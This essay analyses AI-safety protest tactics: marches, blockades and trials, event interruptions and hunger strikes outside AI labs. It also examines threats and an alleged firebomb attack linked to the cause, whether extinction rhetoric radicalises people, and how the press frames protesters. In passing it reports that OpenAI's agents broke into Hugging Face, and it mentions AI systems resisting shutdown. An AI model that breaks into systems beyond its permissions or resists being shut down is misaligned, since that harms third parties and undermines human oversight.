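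Speakers with more relevant experience addressed the rally outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day the company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers took part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left a well-paid job at OpenAI because of his fears, explained recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. He asked viewers to imagine a swarm of AIs writing code, running experiments and training their successors.

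Kokotajlo, a relevant expert, made a sacrifice by resigning from OpenAI, but he did so before the rally, which drew attention to his decision more than it added evidence. The protesters told KTVU that they wanted to alert the public and win support for regulation in the new Congress, which are sensible aims for a televised rally. The rally did not seem to frighten investors, since the company reached a valuation of $1.7 trillion that day.

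The experiments and the civil rights record suggest that lawful marches do little harm to moderates, but nobody appears to have measured whether any of these AI marches changed people's beliefs about the danger of AI. A march is therefore a low-risk way to seek recruits and allies, though whether it persuades doubters is unproven.

### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

Stop AI members repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors between October 2024 and February 2025. The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the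 chain.

The blockade took place on a Saturday, and KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that the offices were closed. It therefore disrupted OpenAI very little and gave nobody much reason to bargain. It makes more sense as a way to attract attention and show commitment by accepting arrest, since the protesters could have legally used the same signs and megaphone on the pavement.

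Three people faced charges: Guido Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. They readily admitted to KQED that they had blocked OpenAI's business, and said they wanted a trial to publicise the danger. If the trial was their main aim, the blockade should be judged as a means of reaching the jury and the reporters covering the case.

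In November 2025, before the trial began, a man climbed on to a San Francisco stage where Altman was talking to the basketball coach Steve Kerr and handed Altman a subpoena. Futurism's *Legal Trouble* reports that Stop AI claimed responsibility on social media. But the man was an investigator from the public defender's office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. According to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*, the office told reporters that it had already tried to serve Altman at his company's headquarters and through its online portal.

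People who saw the clip could easily have mistaken a lawful court procedure for a prank, but it still drew national attention. Quartz reported that Altman would have to appear as a witness, but the court quashed the subpoena that December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

The attention did not last until the trial. Kaufmyn held a press conference at City Hall with about 20 Stop AI members on the morning she was due in court. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's press release. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since she had learned her court date only a few days before.

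Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Kaufmyn, but the jury rejected her necessity defence and convicted her of four misdemeanours. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, over free speech concerns, though some later reports still list all four. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports a sentence of 14 days in jail, plus fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She entered jail on 14 August 2026 and, with the usual credits, had to serve seven days.

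Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, and hers is the only one of the three cases with a reported verdict. Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, the day OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Police jailed Reichstadter that December for returning to OpenAI in apparent violation of a court order. The group's few leading members thus lost much of their time and freedom to the plan of repeated blockades.

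Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". But the verdict is weak evidence that the jurors disbelieved the warning. Necessity is a demanding defence, and a juror could accept everything Russell said about AI and still doubt that chaining the door of a closed office would prevent any of it. Interviews with the jurors would be better evidence of what they believed.

Kaufmyn's jailing drew the international coverage that her press conference had not. In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, which relays a Guardian report, the AI researcher David Krueger says she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) defends her and quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who found it farcical that she was in jail while AI executives were free. Both men were alarmed about AI long before the trial, and Krueger founded a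 non-profit that Stop AI's press coordinator described as loosely affiliated with the group. Their comments show that her jail sentence moved sympathisers, but are not evidence that it persuaded anyone else.

Kaufmyn took the growing alarm among prominent people as a sign that her warnings were getting through. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before she went to jail, and that would have alarmed those people even without the blockades.

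Sceptics could find her credible because she is a retired computing teacher who went to jail at 69, with little to gain and some knowledge of the subject. They could also dismiss her as someone who gets arrested for causes, since she had already spent short periods in jail over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts. Her statements may matter more than her history. She told KQED that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. In a recording from jail that Democracy Now! broadcast, she said that AI was fuelling a fascist state and that technology executives expect to be "uploaded and made immortal". Going to jail gave her a larger audience, but much of what she told that audience was harder to defend than Russell's testimony.

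Stop AI used the tactic again at Anthropic's stock-market listing, where its members sat down in front of the entrance at noon, after the rally with the former researchers. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and released them with citations. Reichstadter, whom Stop AI says it removed in 2025, spoke through a megaphone as the group's co-founder.

The two protests that day show how easily the same news coverage can produce either contrast or guilt by association. A viewer who followed KTVU's report carefully could distinguish the former researchers, who explained a technical worry and broke no law, from the people who blocked the door, but someone half-listening would remember a single protest outside Anthropic that ended in arrests. The researchers could have made this confusion less likely by choosing a different hour or place, or by saying on camera that they had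 nothing to do with the sit-in.

The experiments on other causes suggest that such tactics cost Stop AI some support and do little to help moderates. There is also little sign that the group has caused OpenAI the persistent trouble it hoped to. Gazetteer SF reports that the group has struggled to gain traction in San Francisco despite growing public anger about AI, and that it has begun to direct its protests at City Hall instead.

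### Pull the Plug's interruptions

A few people can interrupt an event and confront executives who can ignore a crowd outside. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes how four members of the British group planned to disrupt a London dinner at which an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, had never taken direct action. She filmed while two others unfurled a banner and shouted slogans against Nvidia and the software company Palantir. Staff or guests wrestled the activists out of the door, and the group posted an edited clip on Instagram.

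Emma said that she wanted to show people who feel powerless that they can make executives uncomfortable. She was addressing people who were already worried, far more than the diners, and she wanted them to act. Judged by that aim, neither the diners' irritation nor the slogans' failure to explain AI risk counts heavily against the action.

A month earlier, another member had stood on a chair at a packed AI conference and said that the men in charge of the technology were at best incompetent and at worst leading everyone into disaster. The clip got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post picked it up. A march by a few hundred people can't count on reaching such a large audience.

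However, likes measure only approval of a clip, and only among people Instagram showed it to. Pull the Plug was still a small group in October, so very few people who liked the speech had joined. Emma signed up because of the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic researcher's resignation. If her case is typical, people become worried through AI news and then find the group through its interruptions. The group could check this by asking each new member what first alarmed them and what made them join.

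The same clip could do harm with a different audience. Conference organisers and company staff decide whom to invite to technical discussions, and moderate experts depend on those invitations. After protesters interrupt a speech, the event's organiser may become warier of anyone who talks about AI catastrophe. This is speculation, but a moderate group could easily check by asking organisers.

### The September 2025 hunger strikes

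Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025, taking water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. On the first day, Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting and said he would fast until he got one.

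Inspired by Reichstadter, Trazzi began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did. He wanted DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same, the demand he later took to his marches. He fainted and, on the advice of two doctors, stopped after about a week. Sheremet carried on, and Reichstadter coached him on nutrition by video call.

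Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days, saying his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei had not replied to him, and Morgan reports that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the protests. The fasts won none of the protesters' demands, but they attracted coverage from Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, a fairly good result for three people with no budget.

Hunger strikes may also have helped to build the movement. Trazzi first became known to the press through his fast, and within ten months he was leading about 400 people through San Francisco. It is impossible to tell how many would have marched if he had never fasted, but the sequence suggests that a hunger strike can give an unknown organiser a reputation that helps him lead more conventional protests. Sceptics may take the same sequence as a sign that fasting benefits the striker, which would make the next striker's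 fast a weaker signal.

### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Elliot Callender, who is 22, began his hunger strike outside Anthropic four days after the company's listing. Reports differ on the start date. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) appeared on 27 November, which would put the start on the 25th. But Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, dates Callender's first daily update to the 23rd and reproduces a post in which he calls 26 November the fourth day. A photograph taken on 30 November shows a sign reading "Day 8", which also fits a start on the 23rd. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found him still there on 2 December, the tenth day.

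Callender's main complaint is about RSI. He published eight conditions and promised to leave if any one of them came true:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products;
- Anthropic halts AI research and training, and spends at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries;
- governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI development;
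- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop RSI in the United States;
- he finds a better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition;
- someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions;
- civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours;
- his health falls below limits that he has set.

The first condition is the cleverest. Anthropic could meet it alone and quickly, and had already told investors in its listing documents that advanced AI could pose existential risks. Callender was asking it to tell customers much the same thing. Passers-by can understand that comparison without believing that AI is dangerous, because it is about whether a company gives everyone the same warning. But the full text he wants is longer, and would also explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources or resist being shut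 down, and describe the Hugging Face hack.

Several other conditions weaken this. A reader who reaches the clauses on decision theory and collapsing infrastructure may decide that an odd young man wrote the list and forget the product warning. The health limits make the fast slightly less alarming, but they protect his life and hardly weaken the fast as a signal.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days, and that he planned to go on to OpenAI. He was thus relying on the company's fear for its reputation as well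 as strangers' sympathy.

| Hunger striker | Place | Start and length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September 2025, 30 days | No meeting; stopped as his health failed |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | Early September 2025, about a week | No response; stopped after fainting |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | Early September 2025, longer than Trazzi but ended before Reichstadter | No response |
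| Elliot Callender | Anthropic, San Francisco | 23 November 2026, still fasting on 2 December | No condition met by then |

### When hunger strikes succeed

Biggs treats the suffering in a hunger strike as a message to onlookers, but a fast can also coerce its target if the target would be held responsible for the striker's death. This is clearest in prisons. In 1909 the British authorities released Marion Wallace Dunlop, a jailed campaigner for women's votes, after she had refused food for 91 hours. Because she was in their custody, they would have been blamed if she had died.

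Being in custody gives hunger strikers leverage but does not guarantee that they win. Within months of the first suffragette hunger strike, British prisons were force-feeding suffragettes, and in 1913 Parliament passed a law that let the government release weakened strikers and arrest them again once they recovered. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in 1981 without winning the political status they demanded. But many Irish nationalists rallied to them, and Bobby Sands, one of the ten, was elected to the British Parliament during his fast.

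A fast can also work because its targets have a personal bond with the person fasting. Gandhi's fast at Ahmedabad led the mill owners to agree to arbitration within days. Some of them were his friends, and he later admitted that his fast had put unfair pressure on them.

Famous hunger strikes make the tactic look more effective than it is, because few people remember the ones that ended quietly. The famous cases do suggest that a fast is more likely to win a concession if the target is responsible for the striker or cares about them, if it can meet the demand, and if people whose good opinion it needs are watching.

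The main objection to fasting outside an AI company is that the hunger strike is a prisoner's tactic, and the strikers are not prisoners. Anthropic does not hold Reichstadter or Callender in custody, and either could eat at any time. If one of them died, many people would blame him or his friends before they blamed the company.

The strikers reply that the company does owe them something, because it is putting their lives at risk. Reichstadter told the San Francisco Standard that Anthropic is building technology that endangers him and his children, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges the danger. Reichstadter and his supporters could cite the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Amodei signed.

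A sceptic would find this reply circular, since it assumes the danger that the fast is supposed to prove. But Amodei says he believes in the danger, and so do many of his employees, so the reply has more force against Anthropic than against a company whose leaders dismiss the risk. This was one argument for choosing Anthropic over less cautious rivals. Staff who care about safety have to walk past the striker each morning, and may start to question their managers.

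Anthropic made no concessions to Reichstadter in 30 days, so any such pressure was too weak to produce even a meeting. The fast may still have changed individual employees' views, which an outsider could not see. Former employees could say whether anyone discussed it at work and whether it influenced anyone's decision to leave or speak out. Such evidence would support the strikers' case more than another month of fasting would.

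Unlike marches, hunger strikes may also lead supporters to harm themselves by copying them. Trazzi copied Reichstadter and fainted, and a 71-year-old supporter told the San Francisco Standard that she might fast too. An organiser who praises one striker cannot control who else starts a fast. The benefit is also likely to be limited, because a fast is mainly evidence of the striker's sincerity. The tactic suits a campaigner who needs attention or wants to trouble the conscience of people who already see the danger.

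The table rates the evidence for AI protest specifically, so a well-established finding about another movement counts only as far as it carries over.

| Tactic | Likely gain | Likely cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful march | Recruits, allies and some attention | Mixed messages; a small or unrepresentative crowd | Fair that it does moderates little harm; weak that it raises belief |
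| Rally led by former insiders | Reasons from credible speakers; possibly more belief | Confusion with disruptive groups nearby | Weak: mostly theory |
| Blockade and arrest | Attention, especially if a court punishes someone; perhaps a little support for moderates | Lower liking for the group; jail, court orders and lost time | Fair on lower liking; weak on the rest |
| Interrupting an event | Wide reach online; a route into activism for worried people | Irritated hosts; little explanation of the danger | Weak: likes and members' accounts |
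| Hunger strike | Proof of sincerity; coverage; possible unease among sympathetic staff | Injury, imitation and no concession | Weak: theory, prison cases and four AI fasts |

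## Threats and violence linked to the cause

Campaigners can choose their own tactics, but they cannot control what strangers who share their fears do. Twice within five months, police investigated a threat or attack against OpenAI in which the suspect had some connection to an AI protest group. Nobody was hurt either time, and the latest reports mention no conviction in either case. Critics still treated both as evidence that talk of human extinction is dangerous in itself.

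### How people blame a cause for one person's act

A violent act can damage the reputations of people only distantly connected to the suspect, even when every reported connection is true. The man accused of the April 2026 attack had posted in PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, and well-known scientists signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. A reader who learns of these connections may associate the scientists with a man the scientists had never heard of. A shared label can create that association faster. Fortune (2026) introduced the suspect as a 20-year-old "AI doomer", a mocking term that people also use for professors and policy researchers who think AI could be catastrophic.

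Whether it is fair to blame a group for a suspect's threats or violence depends mostly on what the group did. The case for blame is stronger if the suspect held a position in the group, or if its leaders excused violence or ignored warning signs they saw. It is weaker if the suspect would probably have acted anyway. Sharing an opinion with a violent person is weak grounds for blame, because any large cause will have some violent supporters.

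Blame for threats or violence sticks to moderates if people then trust them less or find the warning about AI risk less believable. This can happen even when the accusation is unfair.

### The November 2025 lockdown

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Techdirt reports that the company told staff to remove their badges on the way out and to avoid clothes with its logo.

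In its own account, Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI said it had kept Kirchner away from the money, warned the police and expelled him. Shortly before the lockdown, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of the group.

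Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* reported that it was not yet clear whether Kirchner had made the threats. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest for missing a hearing in the blockade case. He was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested the allegations.

Kirchner helped to found and lead Stop AI, so if the allegations are true, the group cannot dismiss him as a stranger who misread its message. But its leaders responded to the warning signs by reporting him to the police, which was bound to bring the group bad publicity. This is much stronger evidence of commitment to nonviolence than condemning violence after the fact, which any group would do whether or not it meant it. The main weakness of this defence is that much of the public account of his expulsion comes from Stop AI itself.

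The case is also poor evidence that civil disobedience leads to violence. Guido Reichstadter, the other founder, had broken the law in protests for years, and the reports of his arrests describe blockades and trespass.

### The April 2026 attack and the criminal case

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an affidavit by an FBI agent, is the main public account of the attack. It alleges that at about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

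Officers say he was carrying kerosene, incendiary devices and a document that opposed AI and discussed "our impending extinction". The document said its author had killed or tried to kill Altman, and it listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

An affidavit of this kind only has to show reasonable grounds for an arrest, and nobody has cross-examined the agent who wrote it. Readers can easily forget this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) opens by saying that Moreno-Gama threw the device, and notes only near the end that he is presumed innocent.

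State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, of Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Courthouse News reports that they also say he travelled with a gun, a knife and a list of targets. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices under federal law.

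His public defender, Diamond Ward, disputes both his intent and the seriousness of the charges. She called the case "a property crime at best" at his first appearance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) quotes Ward as saying he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

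On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August. The outcome of that hearing is unclear.

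| Claim | Who makes it | Status in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Gama attacked Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | State and federal prosecutors, citing video | Alleged; he denies the state charges |
| He intended to kill Altman | Prosecutors, citing the document | Disputed; Ward says he had no desire to harm anyone |
| He had acute psychosis at the time | Ward | The court has heard about a diagnosis but made no reported finding on his state of mind that night |
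| Someone helped him | Police, as a suspicion | Unproven |
| The attack was domestic terrorism | The U.S. attorney, but only if evidence shows he meant to change policy or coerce officials | Not one of the charges announced in April |

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the search for a young woman who called the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The suspicion that the suspect had a helper rests on this call, and she may have had nothing to do with the attack. If she turned out to belong to an AI protest group, the case against that group would become much more serious.

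The document's author also justified the violence by writing that he was urging others to kill, so he had to lead by example and show that he was "fully sincere". Credibility-enhancing displays rest on the same reasoning, but the attack, like a hunger strike, is evidence of sincerity and not of the danger. A hunger striker can at least earn some trust by accepting harm personally, while an attacker tries to harm others, which gives people a reason to avoid anyone who sounds similar.

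### What the groups said

PauseAI (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. It said the suspect had no role in the organisation but had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. Discord later banned him for his behaviour outside the platform.

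Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that the server was global and separate from the channels her group uses to organise. She said that PauseAI vets volunteers and that the suspect had gone no further towards joining. Stop AI reported a shorter contact several months before the attack, in which the suspect joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone gave him a firm yes.

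The Future of Life Institute published *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) on the day of the attack, calling it "despicable and utterly indefensible".

All three organisations had an interest in distancing themselves from the attack. PauseAI's statement is the most useful because it gives figures that Discord, the police or former members could contradict. On the facts reported so far, it is mostly unfair to blame PauseAI for the attack, because anyone could join its Discord server, the server's rules banned violence, and moderators had acted on the one message that worried them.

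The suspect's messages are more troubling when read together. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that his tone hardened over time and that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone who knew about the later charges could read this as a threat, but a moderator at the time could reasonably have taken it as a call to join a march. Many worried people write this way, and a group that reported all of them to the police would soon drive its members away.

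Stop AI's exchange with the suspect shows a drawback of banning talk of violence. The ban kept such talk off the forum and made the group's position clear, but his silence meant nobody there knew what he was thinking. A moderator could have contacted him privately to ask why he wanted to know, and told the police if the answer was alarming. That might not have changed anything, and volunteers have little training for such conversations. But a group whose central message is that everyone may soon die should expect to attract some distressed people.

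### Whether extinction rhetoric radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. She told Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can be "radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". Her examples of this rhetoric include a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to recognise how little time may be left, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also blames rhetoric about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that other Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence.

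The argument has some force. Someone who is certain that a few named executives will soon kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop them. Campaigners who promote that belief can't be sure every listener will reject the conclusion. Kirchner and Moreno-Gama both feared extinction, and the document in the April case discussed it at length.

Research on radicalisation suggests that extreme beliefs predict violence poorly. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) treat radical opinion and radical action as separate processes, because the great majority of people with radical opinions never act on them and some people commit violence without holding them. A person's reasons for fearing AI therefore cannot by themselves explain why that person attacked someone.

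Weiss-Blatt could still be right that the rhetoric contributes to some attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five million people come to believe AI will probably kill everyone, and that this belief makes one in a million of them violent. Nearly every believer would be harmless, but the belief would still have created five attackers. Two suspects are far too few to estimate the real rate, and nobody knows how many people hold the belief.

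Mental illness is the obvious alternative explanation for the April attack, but rhetoric could still have influenced the attacker. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone or with little help. About a third had a history of mental illness or personality disorder. A person in a psychotic crisis can also base his delusions on what he has been reading. But if illness was the main cause, the attacker might have fixed on another target had he never heard of AI extinction. The trial could provide better evidence, including his full messages, the order in which he read things and when he became ill.

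One weakness in Lehane's position is that AI executives, including Altman, have issued the same warning. According to eWeek, Altman called the fear justified in his response to the attack. If hearing about extinction drives vulnerable people to violence, a chief executive with a worldwide audience may frighten more of them than a protest group does. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make its critics sound dangerous. Lehane may still be right, but his accusation is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from someone with nothing at stake.

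Even if warnings about AI make a few people violent, that doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous. Doctors don't stop reporting an epidemic because a frightened person may attack a laboratory, though they can be careful about how they report it. AI campaigners can likewise keep warning people but drop what makes violence seem reasonable, such as unsupported certainty, a deadline only months away or blaming the whole problem on a few villains. Nobody appears to have tested whether near-certain warnings like Stop AI's make people more willing to use violence than warnings that give a lower estimate of the risk. An experiment could measure people's approval of violence after they read each version.

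Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that groups that want to destroy technology violently are clearly distinct from those that want AI regulation or a pause. He said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

His distinction works well for PauseAI but needs some adjustment for Stop AI, which wants governments to destroy existing models but rejects violence as a way to achieve this. The suspect and the peaceful campaigners may also agree about the danger, but they differ in the means they accept. Reporters and officials will make fewer mistakes if they sort AI critics by their willingness to hurt people rather than by how frightened they are.

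Lubrano also thinks that ignoring people's concerns can make violence more likely. He cites the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections to machinery. This is a reason for officials to meet peaceful critics, but it is weaker as an explanation of the April attack, because AI critics were already getting meetings in Congress by then. Elmore was flying to Washington for some of those meetings when the attack happened.

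Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that the attack made nonviolent organising more important because organising can "give people something other than violence to do". Elmore presents her work in Washington as democratic change by democratic means. Some historical evidence supports them. In *Unwanted Children*, a study of Italy between 1966 and 1973, Della Porta and Tarrow (1986) found that violence by small groups grew as mass protest declined. If frustrated activists turn to violence when peaceful protest fades, an active movement might keep some of them from doing so. But some of Italy's violent militants had come from the protest movement, so organising can also bring together people who later radicalise one another.

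The two OpenAI cases seem to count against Sizemore's argument, since Kirchner had led a nonviolent group and Moreno-Gama had found two such groups. But they are a biased sample, because someone who considered violence and then handed out leaflets instead would not appear in the news. A group could look for such people by confidentially asking members what they would have done if they had not joined, though they might not answer honestly.

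Groups may also be able to prevent violence by noticing warning signs early. In nearly two-thirds of the cases studied by Gill and colleagues, the person had told family or friends what they intended to do. Stop AI's members were in that position with Kirchner, and they called the police. People without friends in a movement may tell nobody, or only strangers online.

### Whether the attack damaged concern about AI risk

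The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long warned about AI risk, condemned the attack as immoral in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and added, "Nothing hurts your cause more." That last claim is empirical and much harder to establish, but his moral judgement does not depend on it.

Wasow found that riots in the 1960s reduced the Democratic vote, which gives some support to the idea that violence hurts a cause. But those riots were large and spread across many cities, and a single attack that injured nobody may have little effect on an election. The experiments suggest that violence does not hurt the cause, but their participants could tell the groups apart, whereas Goldman had to explain to readers after the April attack that PauseAI and Stop AI were different organisations.

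The attack immediately took up the groups' time and worried some of their volunteers. Elmore had to answer questions about a man she did not know while preparing a demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with legislators. Sizemore said that some Stop AI members felt anxious about the association. Neither account shows what the public concluded.

The most prominent polls from that spring are of little use in judging how the attack affected public opinion. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites a Gallup survey, released in March, before the attack, in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 per cent and the share who felt excited had fallen from 36 to 22 per cent. It also cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, in which 23 per cent of the public expected AI to have a good long-term effect on jobs,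 compared with 73 per cent of experts. Stanford published the index on 13 April, too soon to capture any reaction to the attack. Neither result concerns belief that AI could cause extinction or trust in those who warn about it.

The same article shows that people could also hold the attack against the AI industry. It condemned the violence but blamed a wider public backlash partly on executives' tone-deaf messages, and cited fears about jobs and electricity bills. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone had fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre and left a note that read "No Data Centers" and did not mention extinction. The backlash may explain why some people on social media seemed to celebrate the attacks, but it explains the Altman case less convincingly, because the document in that case dwelt on extinction.

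Protest turnout suggests that the movement kept growing despite any damage from the attack. Stop the AI Race's San Francisco march in July drew about twice as many people as its march there in March. But the July march also attracted people with other complaints about AI, and it might have been larger without the attack. PauseAI's sign-ups surged later in the year, but without figures from March and April, nobody can tell whether they had fallen after the attack.

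None of these figures isolates the effect of the attack on concern about AI risk. Donations and votes would be no easier to interpret, because funders often agree to grants months in advance and a legislator who votes against an AI safety bill may have opposed it before the attack.

A better test would use a poll that was already under way on 10 April and asked about AI extinction. Pollsters could compare people who answered just before the attack with similar people who answered just after. The groups' own diaries might show more about how legislators reacted. Elmore already had meetings scheduled in Congress when the attack happened, so she could report how many offices cancelled and whether the other meetings focused on AI policy or Moreno-Gama.

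## How news coverage portrays AI activists

Legislators and voters usually learn about a protest from reporters, who decide whom to quote, what to call the protesters and whether to explain their demands. Two accounts of the same march could therefore leave readers with very different ideas of how credible the protesters' warnings about AI are.

### The protest paradigm

The protest paradigm is the tendency of news reports to dwell on protesters' appearance, disorder and arrests more than on their case. According to Lee (2014), Chan and Lee put forward the idea in 1984 to describe coverage that makes protest and dissent look illegitimate. Douglas McLeod and James Hertog later divided the pattern into five features, which McLeod (2007), in *News Coverage and Social Protest*, lists:

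- *Story frame:* reporters present the protest as a crime, a riot or a carnival, and less often as one side of a debate.
- *Official sources:* they rely on the police and other officials, so the story reflects the views of people in power.
- *Public opinion:* they make protesters look like an isolated minority by quoting bystanders, generalising about what the public thinks, or stressing the laws and customs that protesters broke.
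- *Delegitimisation:* they leave out the reasons for the protest, so that it looks pointless, or call it a failure while ignoring gains such as new recruits.
- *Demonisation:* they exaggerate the threat from protesters or dwell on costs such as traffic jams, damage and policing.

Much of this pattern comes from habit. McLeod describes it as a template that journalists learn in training and at work, and fall back on when a deadline is near. Officials also help reporters work quickly, and quoting them adds prestige to a story and makes it look objective.

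Protesters who want coverage therefore face a dilemma. The press in Minneapolis largely ignored a campaign against pornography until demonstrators ransacked an adult bookshop, and then criticised them harshly. Nieman Lab's *Riot or resistance?* (2020) describes the same cycle, in which journalists pay little attention to undramatic protests, protesters do something dramatic, and the coverage then focuses on the drama. A hunger strike may partly avoid this problem because it is dramatic but involves no damage or disorder for reporters to describe.

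McLeod and Hertog expected coverage to follow the template more closely when a group had more extreme aims or more militant tactics. *Political Satire and Occupy Wall Street* (Young, 2013) cites later research that found tactics affected coverage more than aims did. If that holds for AI protest, PauseAI should get more respectful coverage than Stop AI because its tactics are less militant, although both groups make far-reaching demands.

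Respectful coverage can still leave readers uninformed. McLeod read everything the Los Angeles Times published over four days about the Day without Immigrants, a set of peaceful mass marches in May 2006. Reporters interviewed many of the marchers and mostly described them as spirited and peaceful. But none of the 33 stories, columns and editorials explained the immigration debate in enough detail for a reader to form a view on policy. McLeod attributes the warm tone partly to the size of the marches and to wealthy employers' interest in immigrant labour. AI marches of a few hundred people are much easier to ignore, though the protesters have some powerful allies in the company leaders who have called for a way to slow AI.

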